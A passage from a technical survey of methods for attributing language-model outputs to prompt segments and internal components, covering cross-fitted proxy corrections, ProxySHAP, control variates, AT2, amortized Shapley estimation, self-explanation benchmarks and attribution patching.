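Witter and colleagues show that, for a linear proxy and Shapley values, a correction computed from the same runs used to fit the proxy is exactly zero. The same holds for Banzhaf values if the researcher fits the proxy to uniform masks without a penalty. With ContextCite's penalised fit, the correction would add back the 0.04 that the penalty takes from each non-zero weight, but it would not fix any other error.

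Cross-fitting avoids the problem. The researcher divides the runs into ten parts, fits a proxy to nine of them and corrects it with the tenth, then repeats this for each part and averages the ten estimates. This uses every run for both fitting and correcting, but never for the same proxy. With trees as proxies, Witter and colleagues found cross-fitting more accurate in 90 of the 112 combinations of dataset and weighting they tried. The error without it was typically 1.8 times larger.

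Thies and colleagues report the opposite for ProxySHAP, their extension of the method to interactions. Accuracy fell when they used separate runs for fitting and correcting, so ProxySHAP uses the same runs for both. The two findings may be compatible, because a single split leaves fewer runs for each step, whereas ten-part cross-fitting leaves 90% of them for fitting.

Cross-fitting took 2.6 to 9.9 times as long with trees, but the extra time matters little when each run of a large language model takes far more compute than fitting a tree. Cross-fitting therefore seems the better choice for the values of single segments. For interactions, neither paper compares ten-part cross-fitting with reusing the runs.

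### How ProxySHAP gets interactions from trees

ProxySHAP fits boosted trees to sampled runs, as ProxySPEX does, but it calculates interactions directly from the leaves of each tree. A leaf is the end of a branch, where the tree gives its prediction. Suppose a leaf predicts c, and the path to it tests d different segments. For a group of s segments that all appear on that path, the leaf adds

c × (−1)ᵘ / 2^(d − s)

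to the group's Banzhaf interaction, where u is the number of segments in the group that must be absent to reach the leaf. If the path doesn't test every segment in the group, the leaf adds nothing. Shapley interactions have a similar formula.

The three leaves of the earlier tree for a fact that appears twice contribute as follows:

| Leaf | Prediction | Added to copy 1 | Added to copy 2 | Added to the pair |
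|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 present | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy 1 absent, copy 2 present | 4 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Both absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | 2 | −4 |

These totals match the values calculated directly from f. Thies and colleagues found this calculation between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster than going through Fourier coefficients, except for some very shallow trees. When the target is a large language model, the more important benefit is that ProxySHAP, unlike ProxySPEX, doesn't have to discard small coefficients.

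### Why correcting interactions adds noise

ProxySHAP can then correct the trees' interactions with MSR, but the correction is much noisier for groups than for single segments. Thies and colleagues prove that, for Shapley interactions among k segments with k at least 2, the variance of an MSR estimate is at most proportional to

M² × n^(k − 1) / m,

where M is the largest absolute value of the function it is applied to. For a correction, M is the proxy's largest error. With 100 segments, the fraction n^(k − 1)/m is 100/m for pairs and 10,000/m for groups of three. Bringing it down to 0.01 takes 10,000 runs for pairs and a million for groups of three.

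The proof also contains an exact formula, which supplies the missing constants. This table applies it to a proxy that is off by 1 under every mask:

| Group size | Variance × m, 30 segments | Variance × m, 100 segments | Typical error with 100 segments and 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 10.5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 79 | 223 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 719 | 5,770 | 1.07 |

Most of the noise comes from rare masks with very large weights. With 100 segments, a run that keeps only one pair of segments has a weight of 5,050 in that pair's estimate. A run that keeps only one group of three has a weight of 166,650 in that group's estimate.

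The noise also affects groups that don't interact. Suppose the trees are off by 0.1 under every mask and the researcher has 5,000 runs. The correction then adds a typical error of 0.02 to each of the 4,950 pairs, including those for which the trees correctly gave zero. This error is small next to the interaction of −4 between two copies of a fact. But for each of the 161,700 groups of three, the typical error is 0.11, and the squared errors add up to about 1,870, compared with 16 for the square of a single true interaction of 4.

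Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly when n is below 30. For larger n, they advise using it only if the number of runs is much larger than n^(k − 1), which in their experiments on medium-sized problems meant more than 10,000 runs. The theorem assumes that the function is fixed before the masks are chosen. ProxySHAP reuses its runs, which breaks this assumption, so the bound is only a guide.

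Their tests on 32 tabular datasets broadly support the advice. The correction reliably improved the Shapley values of single features. For pairs of features, it helped on datasets with up to 90 features if there were enough runs. For groups of three, it made the estimates worse above 30 features, even with many runs. The correction was less useful for Banzhaf interactions. With 35,000 runs, it stopped helping pairs at around 35 features.

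For a prompt with 100 sentences, a researcher should therefore correct the Shapley values of individual sentences but usually leave the trees' interaction estimates uncorrected. Those estimates will still contain the trees' errors.

### What the 54-dataset benchmark covers

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX and with KernelSHAP-IQ, which extends Kernel SHAP to interactions. They report that, across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had the lowest error with both small and large numbers of runs, often by orders of magnitude, although KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes did better for pairs when there were many runs and the dataset had about 30 features.

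Very little of this evidence concerns language:

| Type of data | Datasets | Models explained | Removable parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 46 | 22 TabPFN models (a neural network for tables), 24 boosted-tree models | 12–1,776 |
| Images | 5 | Image classifiers | 14–25 |
| Molecules | 2 | Graph neural networks | 25 and 35 |
| Text | 1 | DistilBERT | 14 |

The text dataset consists of film reviews with only 14 removable parts each. A small classifier like DistilBERT can be run on all 16,384 possible masks, so a proxy is hardly necessary. The result provides little evidence about prompts with 100 sentences or models that generate text.

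For all the datasets with more than 35 removable parts, the model being explained is made of boosted trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this may favour a proxy made of trees. They also tested artificial functions with 70 and 90 parts, and CLIP on captioned images. The CLIP inputs had 60 to 72 parts, which makes them the closest to a long prompt. ProxySHAP did better than ProxySPEX there too, but the correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the results.

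The comparison may also understate how well ProxySPEX can perform, because Thies and colleagues gave both methods the same default trees instead of tuning them. They did this to isolate the effect of how each method extracts interactions, but a user would tune ProxySPEX. On two of the largest datasets, better tree settings helped ProxySHAP but not ProxySPEX, so tuning might not close the gap.

### Correcting a substitute language model

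The same identity applies when g is a small language model running on the same masks as the target. Suppose the outputs of the two models have the same variance across masks, σ², and a correlation of ρ. The variance of their difference is then

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2(1 − ρ)σ².

With a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference is 0.2σ², or one fifth of the target's variance. Averaging the difference over 200 masks is therefore as precise as averaging the target's output over 1,000.

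Statisticians call the easily computed function a control variate. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, multiply it by a constant that minimises the remaining variance, leaving (1 − ρ²)σ². At a correlation of 0.9 this is 0.19σ², hardly better than the plain difference. The constant matters more if the small model reacts too weakly. In the flipped-label experiments, the smallest Qwen3 model underestimated the labels' combined effect by a factor of about 3.6. If its outputs varied 3.6 times less than the target's at the same correlation of 0.9, the plain difference would keep 58% of the target's variance and the scaled version 19%.

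Goldwasser and Hooker use a simple mathematical approximation of the model as their control variate, because they can calculate its Shapley values exactly or prepare them in advance. On tables with about 20 features, this sometimes reduced the variance by as much as 90%. There is no such shortcut for a small language model, so the researcher has to estimate its values from many additional runs. If m masks go to both models and M more go only to the substitute, the total variance is

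2(1 − ρ)σ²/m + σ²/M.

This table shows the cheapest way to match the precision of 1,000 runs of a 70-billion-parameter target. It assumes that the compute per run is proportional to the number of parameters:

| Substitute | Correlation | Runs of both models | Extra substitute runs | Total compute, in target runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1,000 |
| 8B | 0.9 | 343 | 2,396 | 656 |
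| 1B | 0.9 | 253 | 4,768 | 325 |
| 1B | 0.8 | 475 | 6,329 | 572 |
| 1B | 0.5 | 1,119 | 9,426 | 1,269 |

Variance falls fivefold, but with the 8-billion-parameter substitute total compute falls by only a third, because the substitute's own runs account for nearly half of it. A 1-billion-parameter substitute would save more compute even if its correlation with the target were only 0.8, but at 0.5 the correction would take more compute than using the target alone. For a target behind an API, the number of target runs may matter more than total compute, which makes the correction more attractive.

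These formulas use the correlation between the two models' outputs under random masks of one prompt. AttriBoT's correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 are between leave-one-out scores pooled over many prompts, so they can't be used here. The researcher should also subtract each model's average output before applying MSR. A small model may give the response a much lower log-probability under every mask, and MSR would turn that constant gap into noise.

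This kind of correction can't save computation on individual leave-one-out scores, because measuring the proxy's error for one segment takes the same two target runs as computing the exact score. It could still help with averages over many prompts, such as how much a model's responses depend on its system instructions. A researcher could score every prompt with the proxy and correct the average using target runs on a random sample.

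Published tests of this idea on prompt attribution are hard to find, and the closest examples come from other problems. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) pairs low-compute and high-compute evaluations to decide how much each contributor to an AI marketplace should receive. It notes that the saving depends on both the remaining variance and the compute needed for the low-compute evaluations, which also limits the 8-billion-parameter substitute in the table.

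*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) uses a control variate to divide the energy used by a batch of language-model requests among the individual requests. The method needed far fewer samples when one engine processed the batch. It helped little in a distributed system once the routing of requests changed, because the proxy calculation assumed the original routing and no longer tracked the real one.

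A substitute language model could fail in the same way if it reacts differently to heavily cut prompts. The researcher can check by first running both models on a small number of masks. If 50 shared masks give a correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.83 to 0.94, which is precise enough to decide whether the correction is worth using.

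## Training a model to predict ablation effects

Fitted surrogates and the corrections in the previous section need new runs of the target model for every prompt, but a trained predictor needs them only during training. ESCI, the network described earlier for text-only models, also works this way, but it was trained mostly on intact prompts rather than ablated ones.

### The objective and the break-even count

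For training input i, let fᵢ(S) be the target's measured output when only the segments in S remain. The predictor reads the intact prompt and response and gives each segment a score. Its prediction f̂ᵢ(S) is the sum of the scores of the segments in S. Training adjusts the predictor's parameters, θ, to minimise

Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢ(Sᵢⱼ) − f̂ᵢ(Sᵢⱼ))²,

where j runs over the masks tried on input i. ContextCite minimises a similar error for one prompt at a time. Here, a single θ has to work for every prompt.

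This formula gives the number of inputs needed to recover the training cost:

break-even count = training cost / (cost per input of the method it replaces − cost per input of the predictor).

AT2 (Attribution with Attention), the method proposed in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, shows the scale involved. The researchers trained it on 2,000 examples with 32 ablation runs each, or 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response then took less than half a pass. If all prompts are equally long and every run processes the full length, the break-even counts are roughly:

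| Method replaced | Passes per input | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 32 runs | 32 | 2,030 |
| Leave-one-out, 41 sentences | 41 | 1,580 |
| ContextCite, 256 runs | 256 | 250 |

ContextCite's runs cover only about half the text, which roughly doubles the first count, to about 4,100. Training on short prompts and explaining long ones would lower all three counts. Either way, someone with 100 contracts to audit would do better to run the ablations directly, while a service that attributes thousands of answers a day would quickly make up for the compute used in training.

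### AT2 and the usefulness of each attention head

AT2 uses the attention weights that the target model computes while generating its response. Averaging these weights over all heads is unreliable, partly because heads serve different functions. In an example from the paper, Phi-3.5-mini listed the distances of three field goals in a football match. One head attended strongly to those distances in the prompt, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated text.

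AT2 therefore learns a coefficient for each head. For head h, let aₕ(s) be the total attention that the head gives to the tokens of segment s, averaged over the tokens of the response. The segment's score is

score(s) = Σ θₕ × aₕ(s),

where the sum runs over every head in every layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so θ contains 1,024 numbers.

Suppose a model has only two heads. The first gives sentence A an attention of 0.30 and sentence B 0.05, and the second gives A 0.10 and B 0.50. Averaging ranks B first, with 0.275 against 0.20 for A. If ablations on the training set show that only the first head's attention predicts ablation effects well, training might give the heads coefficients of 2 and 0.1. A would then score 0.61 and B 0.15.

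To collect the training data, the researchers remove each token with a probability of one half by blocking attention to it. AT2's scores therefore estimate the effect of blocking attention to a token. Training starts with equal coefficients for all heads. It maximises the Pearson correlation between the predicted sums and the log-odds of the response across each example's masks, rather than minimising the squared error.

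AT2 is trained on a correlation objective, which ignores the scale of the scores, so it doesn't learn how large an effect is. A user can rank the segments of one prompt by their scores, but can't tell from them whether removing a sentence would halve the probability of the response. The scores are also not a reliable way to detect when a model answered from memory and no segment mattered much.

The researchers compared AT2 with ContextCite's procedure at 32 to 256 runs per prompt, using 400 test examples from each dataset. The tasks were news summaries and three kinds of question answering, with Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini as targets. On the linear datamodeling score and the drop in log-probability after removing the top five segments, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite did with a substantial number of runs. AT2 also consistently beat gradients and average attention, including on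 Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. The researchers trained AT2 on individual tokens, but it also worked for whole sentences.

In tests on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, AT2 did similarly well at tracing a final answer to the reasoning before it. Shortening HotpotQA prompts to the passages AT2 scored highest also improved the target's answers more than doing the same with ContextCite's scores from 32 runs.

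These are strong results for a method that takes less than one forward pass per response. Fast implementations of attention don't store the weights, so AT2 may have to recompute them, but even then it was more than twice as fast as a forward pass. The main practical restriction is that users can't read the attention weights of a model behind an API.

AT2 also has two weaknesses that more training data would not fix. Its scores are additive, so it can't represent interactions such as the redundancy between two copies of the same fact. Attention also affects the probabilities of all the likely next tokens, not only the one the model outputs. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to text relevant to both, so AT2 may attribute the word "cat" to text about dogs.

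### Shapley values from noisy labels

Researchers were training predictors of ablation effects before they applied the idea to large language models. Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network to estimate Shapley values in a single forward pass. Shapley values are the coefficients of the additive formula that best fits f when a set of k segments out of n has a weight proportional to

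1 / (C(n, k) × k × (n − k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size, and the formula has to match f exactly for the empty and full sets. The objective at the start of this section can therefore train a network to produce Shapley values if it includes these weights, and nobody has to compute Shapley values for the training inputs. On tables and images, FastSHAP was orders of magnitude faster than methods that treat each input separately.

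A simpler approach is to estimate Shapley values for the training inputs and train a network to predict them by ordinary regression. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stochastic Amortization* that rough estimates are enough if they are unbiased.

The prompt that states the day of a meeting twice shows why. Each copy has a Shapley value of 2. A cheap estimate measures one copy's contribution in a single random ordering of the segments, which gives 4 if the copy comes first and 0 if it comes second. The estimate is never right, but its average is. A network that predicts 2 for such a copy has an expected squared error of 4 against these labels. A network that predicts 3 has an expected error of (3² + 1²)/2 = 5. In general,

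expected error against noisy labels = error against the true values + variance of the labels.

The variance doesn't depend on the network, so minimising the left side also minimises the error against the true values. Noise in the labels slows training, but bias makes the network learn the wrong answer. If the labels were 1 and 5 instead, the best prediction would be 3 however many examples the network saw. ContextCite's scores would be poor labels because its penalty biases them by moving every weight towards zero. AT2 avoids this problem by learning from the outputs under each mask.

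Covert and colleagues tested the idea on images divided into 196 patches. They trained a network on Kernel SHAP labels and compared its predictions with estimates from a million samples per image. The predictions were about as accurate as Kernel SHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, although the training labels used about a tenth as many. Training on labels from SGD-Shapley, a substantially biased estimator, gave poor results, as the theory predicts.

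They also compared the two approaches at equal compute. Kernel SHAP alone used 2,440 samples per image, while the network used 2,257 per image for its labels and the remaining compute for training. The network was more accurate at every dataset size they tried, from 250 to 10,000 images. The threshold is much lower than AT2's, which is about 2,000 inputs, because the network was trained on the same images it had to explain, so no labelling compute went to other images. A researcher with a fixed collection of prompts could benefit in the same way.

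However, the evidence comes from image classifiers and tabular data. Covert and colleagues found Banzhaf values and LIME scores harder to learn because their scale varies from one input to another. Log-probabilities of responses of different lengths would have the same problem. Covert and colleagues also note that it is hard to know in advance how many samples the labels need.

### Asking a language model what an ablation would do

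A predictor can state the result of an ablation in words instead of producing scores. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to do this for a single removable segment, a hint added to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each hint named one of the four options. The target answered each question with and without the hint. A second model, the explainer, read the question and the hint and predicted whether removing the hint would change the target's answer and what the answer would be.

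The targets were Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each explainer was a copy of one of these models, fine-tuned on about 12,600 measured ablations and tested on 1,395 others. In the "self-explanation" cases, the explainer started as a copy of the target, while the target itself stayed unchanged. The scores were as follows:

| Target | Explainer | Whole statement correct | Changed or unchanged (F1) | New answer correct |
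|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, no training | 8.9% | 44.4 | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 74.2 | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 71.3 | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, no training | 8.1% | 33.4 | 15.5% |

F1 combines precision and recall, and is averaged here over the "changed" and "unchanged" cases. Always predicting "changed" for Qwen would score about 40, so the untrained model was almost no use for predicting its own behaviour. It predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the hint changed the answer to two thirds of the test questions.

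Training clearly works on this task, but it doesn't save any compute. Predicting the answer takes one run of an 8-billion-parameter explainer on a prompt about as long as the original. Removing the hint and running the target also takes one run, and gives the exact result. The denominator of the break-even formula is then zero or negative, so no number of inputs would make up for the compute used in training. A verbal predictor saves compute only if one question replaces many ablation runs.

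### Naming the part of the prompt that matters most

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes a component-attribution task in its benchmark. A helper model divides a prompt into three parts, such as the facts of a problem and the required unit. The researchers remove each part in turn, sample several answers and record how often the answer changes. The target model must then name the part whose removal changes its answer most often. With five samples for the original prompt and five for each removal, one question to the target model replaces 20 runs.

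In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to calculate how many hours two people need for a 360-piece puzzle. The prompt also told the model to give a smaller number than the correct one. The model ignored that instruction and answered "1" all five times. These are the results of the removals:

| Part removed | Answers | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
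| Request for an answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

When asked which part mattered most, the model chose the instruction to give a smaller number. It wrongly predicted that it would follow this instruction, which it had consistently ignored. This mistake is worrying for an auditor because the explanation sounds reasonable and only the ablations show that it is false.

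Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 0.81 on this task without special training. Across different wordings of the question, the average ranged only from 0.79 to 0.82. The one in three expected from guessing is too low a baseline for these scores. Guessing does better than that if two parts tie and both count as correct, and so does always choosing the most common answer.

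Zeng and colleagues therefore prefer a skill score, which subtracts the score of the best simple rule that ignores the individual example. Across nine tasks about a model's own behaviour, DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of 18 models, had an average skill of only 0.147 out of a maximum of 1.

Labels based on five samples are also unreliable. Suppose removing one part of the input truly changes the answer 20% of the time and removing another changes it 10% of the time. With five samples of each, the first part would rank higher only about 49% of the time. Otherwise, the two would tie or the second would rank higher. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels. Taking more samples would reduce these errors, but building the benchmark would require more compute.

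### Whether a model is its own best explainer

In the hint experiment, a copy of each target model explained the target better than the other model did. The gap in fully correct statements was 25 percentage points for Qwen and 7 for Llama. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can.

Much of the gap may arise because a copy of the target knows the same facts and makes the same mistakes. To predict the target's answer without the hint, the explainer can answer the question while ignoring the hint, and a copy's answer will usually match. This advantage doesn't require the explainer to examine how the target reached its answer, so a closely related model might do just as well. In a separate experiment on describing features inside Llama 3.1 8B, the older Llama 3 8B was about as accurate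 as Llama 3.1 8B itself.

Zeng and colleagues found weaker support for self-explanation. They trained explainers to predict how often a change to the prompt would alter a target's answer. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although Qwen3-8B and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS showed an advantage for self-explanation. The researchers conclude that an explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining itself. A user choosing an explainer should therefore test several models instead of assuming the target's own copy is best.

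### Inputs unlike the training set

AT2 has the best evidence of working on new kinds of input. When trained on Dolly 15k, a general instruction dataset, it did about as well on summarization and question answering as when trained on those tasks. This is plausible because AT2 has few parameters to overfit and uses the target model's attention weights for each prompt.

But the shift was moderate. The Dolly prompts had at most 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 tokens of English, so the result is weak evidence about very long documents. AT2 did badly on 10,000-token prompts in the hidden-password test described earlier, but the other existing methods did even worse, so prompt length may have been a bigger problem than unfamiliar data.

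Predictors that answer in words can fail in more ways. Li and colleagues tested theirs on new questions, but with the same hint wording and question format as in training. Zeng and colleagues tried a harder test, training three models by reinforcement learning on roughly 100 datasets and evaluating them on four others. The average skill of all three improved. Training on one type of question often helped with other types. Supervised fine-tuning, the method Li and colleagues used, failed on question types outside the training set.

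A sample of direct ablations can show whether a predictor still works. Testing AT2 on 50 inputs of a new kind, with 32 masks each, would take 1,600 runs, or 2.5% of the compute used to train it. Both teams advise users to check verbal explanations against real interventions, and Zeng and colleagues warn that an unreliable self-report can be worse than none.

### After the target model is updated

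Direct ablation measures the current model, but a trained predictor reflects the version that supplied its training data. After a model update, AT2 partly adapts, because it uses the new version's attention weights, but its coefficients still reflect the old version. Coefficients from a different model are unlikely to work, since the largest ones were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across all layers in Llama 3.1 8B. No published study appears to test old coefficients on a new version of the same model.

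Small updates to the target model may do little harm to a predictor. Zeng and colleagues measured most of their training labels once, on the initial model, even though reinforcement learning then changed the model's behaviour. Recomputing the labels during training made no significant difference, but the training changed the models only slightly. A predictor is probably most at risk when an update teaches the target model facts that it previously had to read in the prompt, because Trinh and colleagues found that this kind of fine-tuning changed attribution rankings considerably.

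If every update requires retraining, each version of the target model has to reach the break-even count separately. For 10,000 responses per version, AT2 would take about 69,000 passes, compared with 320,000 for ContextCite at 32 full-length runs per response. For 1,000 responses, AT2 would take about 64,500 passes and ContextCite 32,000. Repeating the 1,600-run check after an update would show whether retraining is necessary.

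## Estimating the effect of removing attention heads and other components

A researcher can also leave the prompt intact and ablate parts of the network to find out which attention heads or neurons (single units inside a feed-forward layer) produce an answer. Fitted surrogates work here much as they do for text, but small substitute models do not. Researchers mostly use a different proxy, which estimates the effect of an ablation from gradients.

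### Ways to switch off a component

Later layers need some input from every component, so a researcher who removes a component has to replace its output with another value. The usual choices are zero, the component's average output over many prompts, and its output on a different prompt. The last option is called activation patching.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) patch between a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and one that asks for Beijing's. Suppose a head's output is a single number that the rest of the network adds to the log-probability of "Spain". The number is 5 on the Barcelona prompt, 1 on the Beijing prompt and 3 on average. On the Barcelona prompt, replacing the output with zero lowers the log-probability by 5, replacing it with the average lowers it by 2, and patching in the Beijing output lowers it by 4. Patching removes only what differs between the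 two prompts, so it keeps anything the head adds on every prompt, which setting the output to zero would remove.

Setting a component's output to zero can also disturb later layers. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) point out that ablation doesn't really remove a component, because it shifts the network's internal values away from their normal range. In the ProxySPEX study of attention heads, Butler partly compensates for this by scaling up the heads that remain, for example doubling their output when half the heads in a layer are off.

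Removing a head can also cause later components to change their output in a way that makes up for the loss. The measured effect is then small, even though the head contributed directly to the answer.

Directly ablating whole attention heads is often practical. Butler needed about 1.7 seconds on one graphics card to run Llama 3.1 8B on 120 multiple-choice questions under one mask. The model has 1,024 heads, so removing each one in turn would take about half an hour. Proxies become necessary for smaller components, which are far more numerous. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron separately at each token position.

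### Why a smaller model's heads are no guide to the target's

A small model can score the target model's response because both models receive the same prompt, but their attention heads don't correspond one to one. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, five times as many as the 8-billion-parameter version. Even in two models of the same size, the fifth head of a layer can have different functions, because swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged.

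Findings about types of components carry over better between model sizes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) studied circuits, the sets of components that together perform a task, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It found that the same types of components and the same overall algorithm can recur at different sizes. However, which heads did a particular job could change during training, and larger models tended to have larger circuits. In later work on worked examples, Gao and Gao also found the same types of heads in four sizes of Qwen3, but the heads' effects differed in strength.

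Two models with the same architecture and starting weights can need very different circuits. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained two copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same text. One copy was trained normally, and the other was also trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. Both then scored above 99% on a name task, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with "Jessica".

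Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections in each model and kept only the highest-ranked. The other connections took their values from a prompt with the names swapped. These are the numbers of connections needed to recover a given share of the model's original preference for the right name:

| Share recovered | Ordinary training | Training to resist attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
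| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The counts are rough because the experiment tried only a limited set of circuit sizes and the ranking came from a gradient approximation. Still, an eightfold difference between two copies of one model is a strong reason not to infer the target's circuit from another model just because it answers equally well. A small model can suggest what kinds of heads to look for, but the researcher has to locate them in the target.

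### Fitting a surrogate to component masks

Shah and colleagues' method, COAR, repeatedly switches off random sets of a model's components and fits a linear formula to the results. ContextCite does much the same with the sentences of a prompt, but it removes about half of them at a time, whereas COAR switches off only 5% or 10% of the components.

The main tests used image classifiers. In the two ResNets, the components are filters, small pattern detectors that a network applies across an image. In the Vision Transformer, each component is one row of a weight matrix:

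| Network | Components | Runs per image | Runs per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| Vision Transformer | 82,944 | 200,000 | 2.4 |

When new random sets of 5% of ResNet-50's filters were turned off, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured outputs. The next best method, adding up leave-one-out scores, reached 0.34. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation explained, about 42% for COAR and 12% for leave-one-out.

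This test favours COAR, which was fitted to the same kind of masks, while leave-one-out measures each filter with all the others working. COAR also used more than four times as many runs. Shah and colleagues report that COAR still beat the other methods with a half to a fifth as many runs, which would bring the number close to that of leave-one-out. COAR is therefore useful for predicting the effect of removing many components together, but of little use for finding only the effect of removing each one.

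COAR's estimates were accurate enough to guide changes to a network. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues trained a classifier on images in which a blue square often marked aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. Switching off 25 components chosen with COAR raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on other images by at most one point. They also report that COAR's formula was predictive for two small language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2, but most of the evidence concerns images.

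Butler applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 231 multiple-choice questions about US history from MMLU. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the runs, so it can capture interactions. Butler studied three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), and each group had 96 heads. For each group, Butler ran the model under 5,000 random masks and measured its accuracy on the first 120 questions. Butler then used the fitted trees to choose which heads to keep and tested the choice on the other 111 questions.

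At every number of retained heads, the model was more accurate with the heads ProxySPEX chose than with those chosen by Lasso, the linear method, or with the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. Interactions accounted for more of the fitted effects in the deeper layers, particularly interactions between heads in the same layer. These interactions plausibly explain Lasso's weaker results, since the value of a head depends on whether others that can replace it are also retained.

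The test has only 111 questions, though. An accuracy of 60% therefore has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so a narrow lead at any one setting is weak evidence. The consistency across settings is better evidence, but all the settings use the same questions.

As with a prompt of 100 segments, removing every head and every pair of heads directly would have taken 4,657 runs, slightly fewer than the surrogate's 5,000. For all 1,024 heads, measuring every pair would take about 525,000 runs, or ten days at 1.7 seconds each. ProxySPEX at its largest usual budget would take about 82,000 runs, or a day and a half.

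### Replacing the network by its tangent

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the effect of every component without ablating any of them. Let a be a component's original output and a′ its replacement. The estimate is

(a′ − a) × (gradient of the model's measured output with respect to a).

A head's output is a list of numbers, so the researcher multiplies the change in each number by its gradient and adds up the results. The gradient is the slope of the model's output at the original value. The method assumes that this slope stays the same all the way to the replacement value, which makes the estimate a linear approximation.

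The computation takes a forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass on the original, which gives the gradients for all the components at once. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is roughly four forward passes, compared with 1,024 for patching every head of Llama 3.1 8B. If the replacement is zero, the second prompt is unnecessary and the estimate is −a times the gradient.

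The estimate can fail badly when the slope changes between the two values. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the share of its attention that goes to the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

where x is the first token's attention score minus the second's. On the original prompt x is 8, so the head gives the first token 99.97% of its attention. Patching changes x to −2, which cuts the share to 11.9%. If the log-probability of the answer depends on this share with a slope of 5, it falls by 5 × 0.880, or 4.4.

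At x = 8 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.0003. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the change of −10 and by 5, and predicts a fall of only 0.017. Because of this failure, called saturation, a researcher who relied on the estimate would conclude that the patch had no effect, even though it makes the answer about 80 times less likely.

### Measures that start at their minimum

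Some output measures make the estimate useless for every component. Researchers often measure an ablation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original probabilities and those after the ablation. This divergence is smooth and reaches its minimum, zero, when the probabilities are unchanged, so its gradient there is zero. Attribution patching therefore estimates an effect of exactly zero for every component, however important.

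Take a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. An ablation changes both to 0.5. The KL divergence is

0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37,

but the tangent predicts 0. The researcher can avoid the problem by measuring the log-probability of a particular answer, or the difference between the scores of two answers, since neither is normally at its minimum on the original prompt. Another solution is to compute the gradient at some point other than the original run.

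### Two repairs in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues studied attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found two common reasons why it missed important components, one of which was saturated attention. Their fix recalculates the attention shares exactly after a patch and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example above, this gives the change of −0.880 directly, and multiplying by the slope of 5 recovers the true fall of 4.4. For all heads together, the fix takes less computation than two forward passes.

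The other reason was cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is 5 − 5 = 0.

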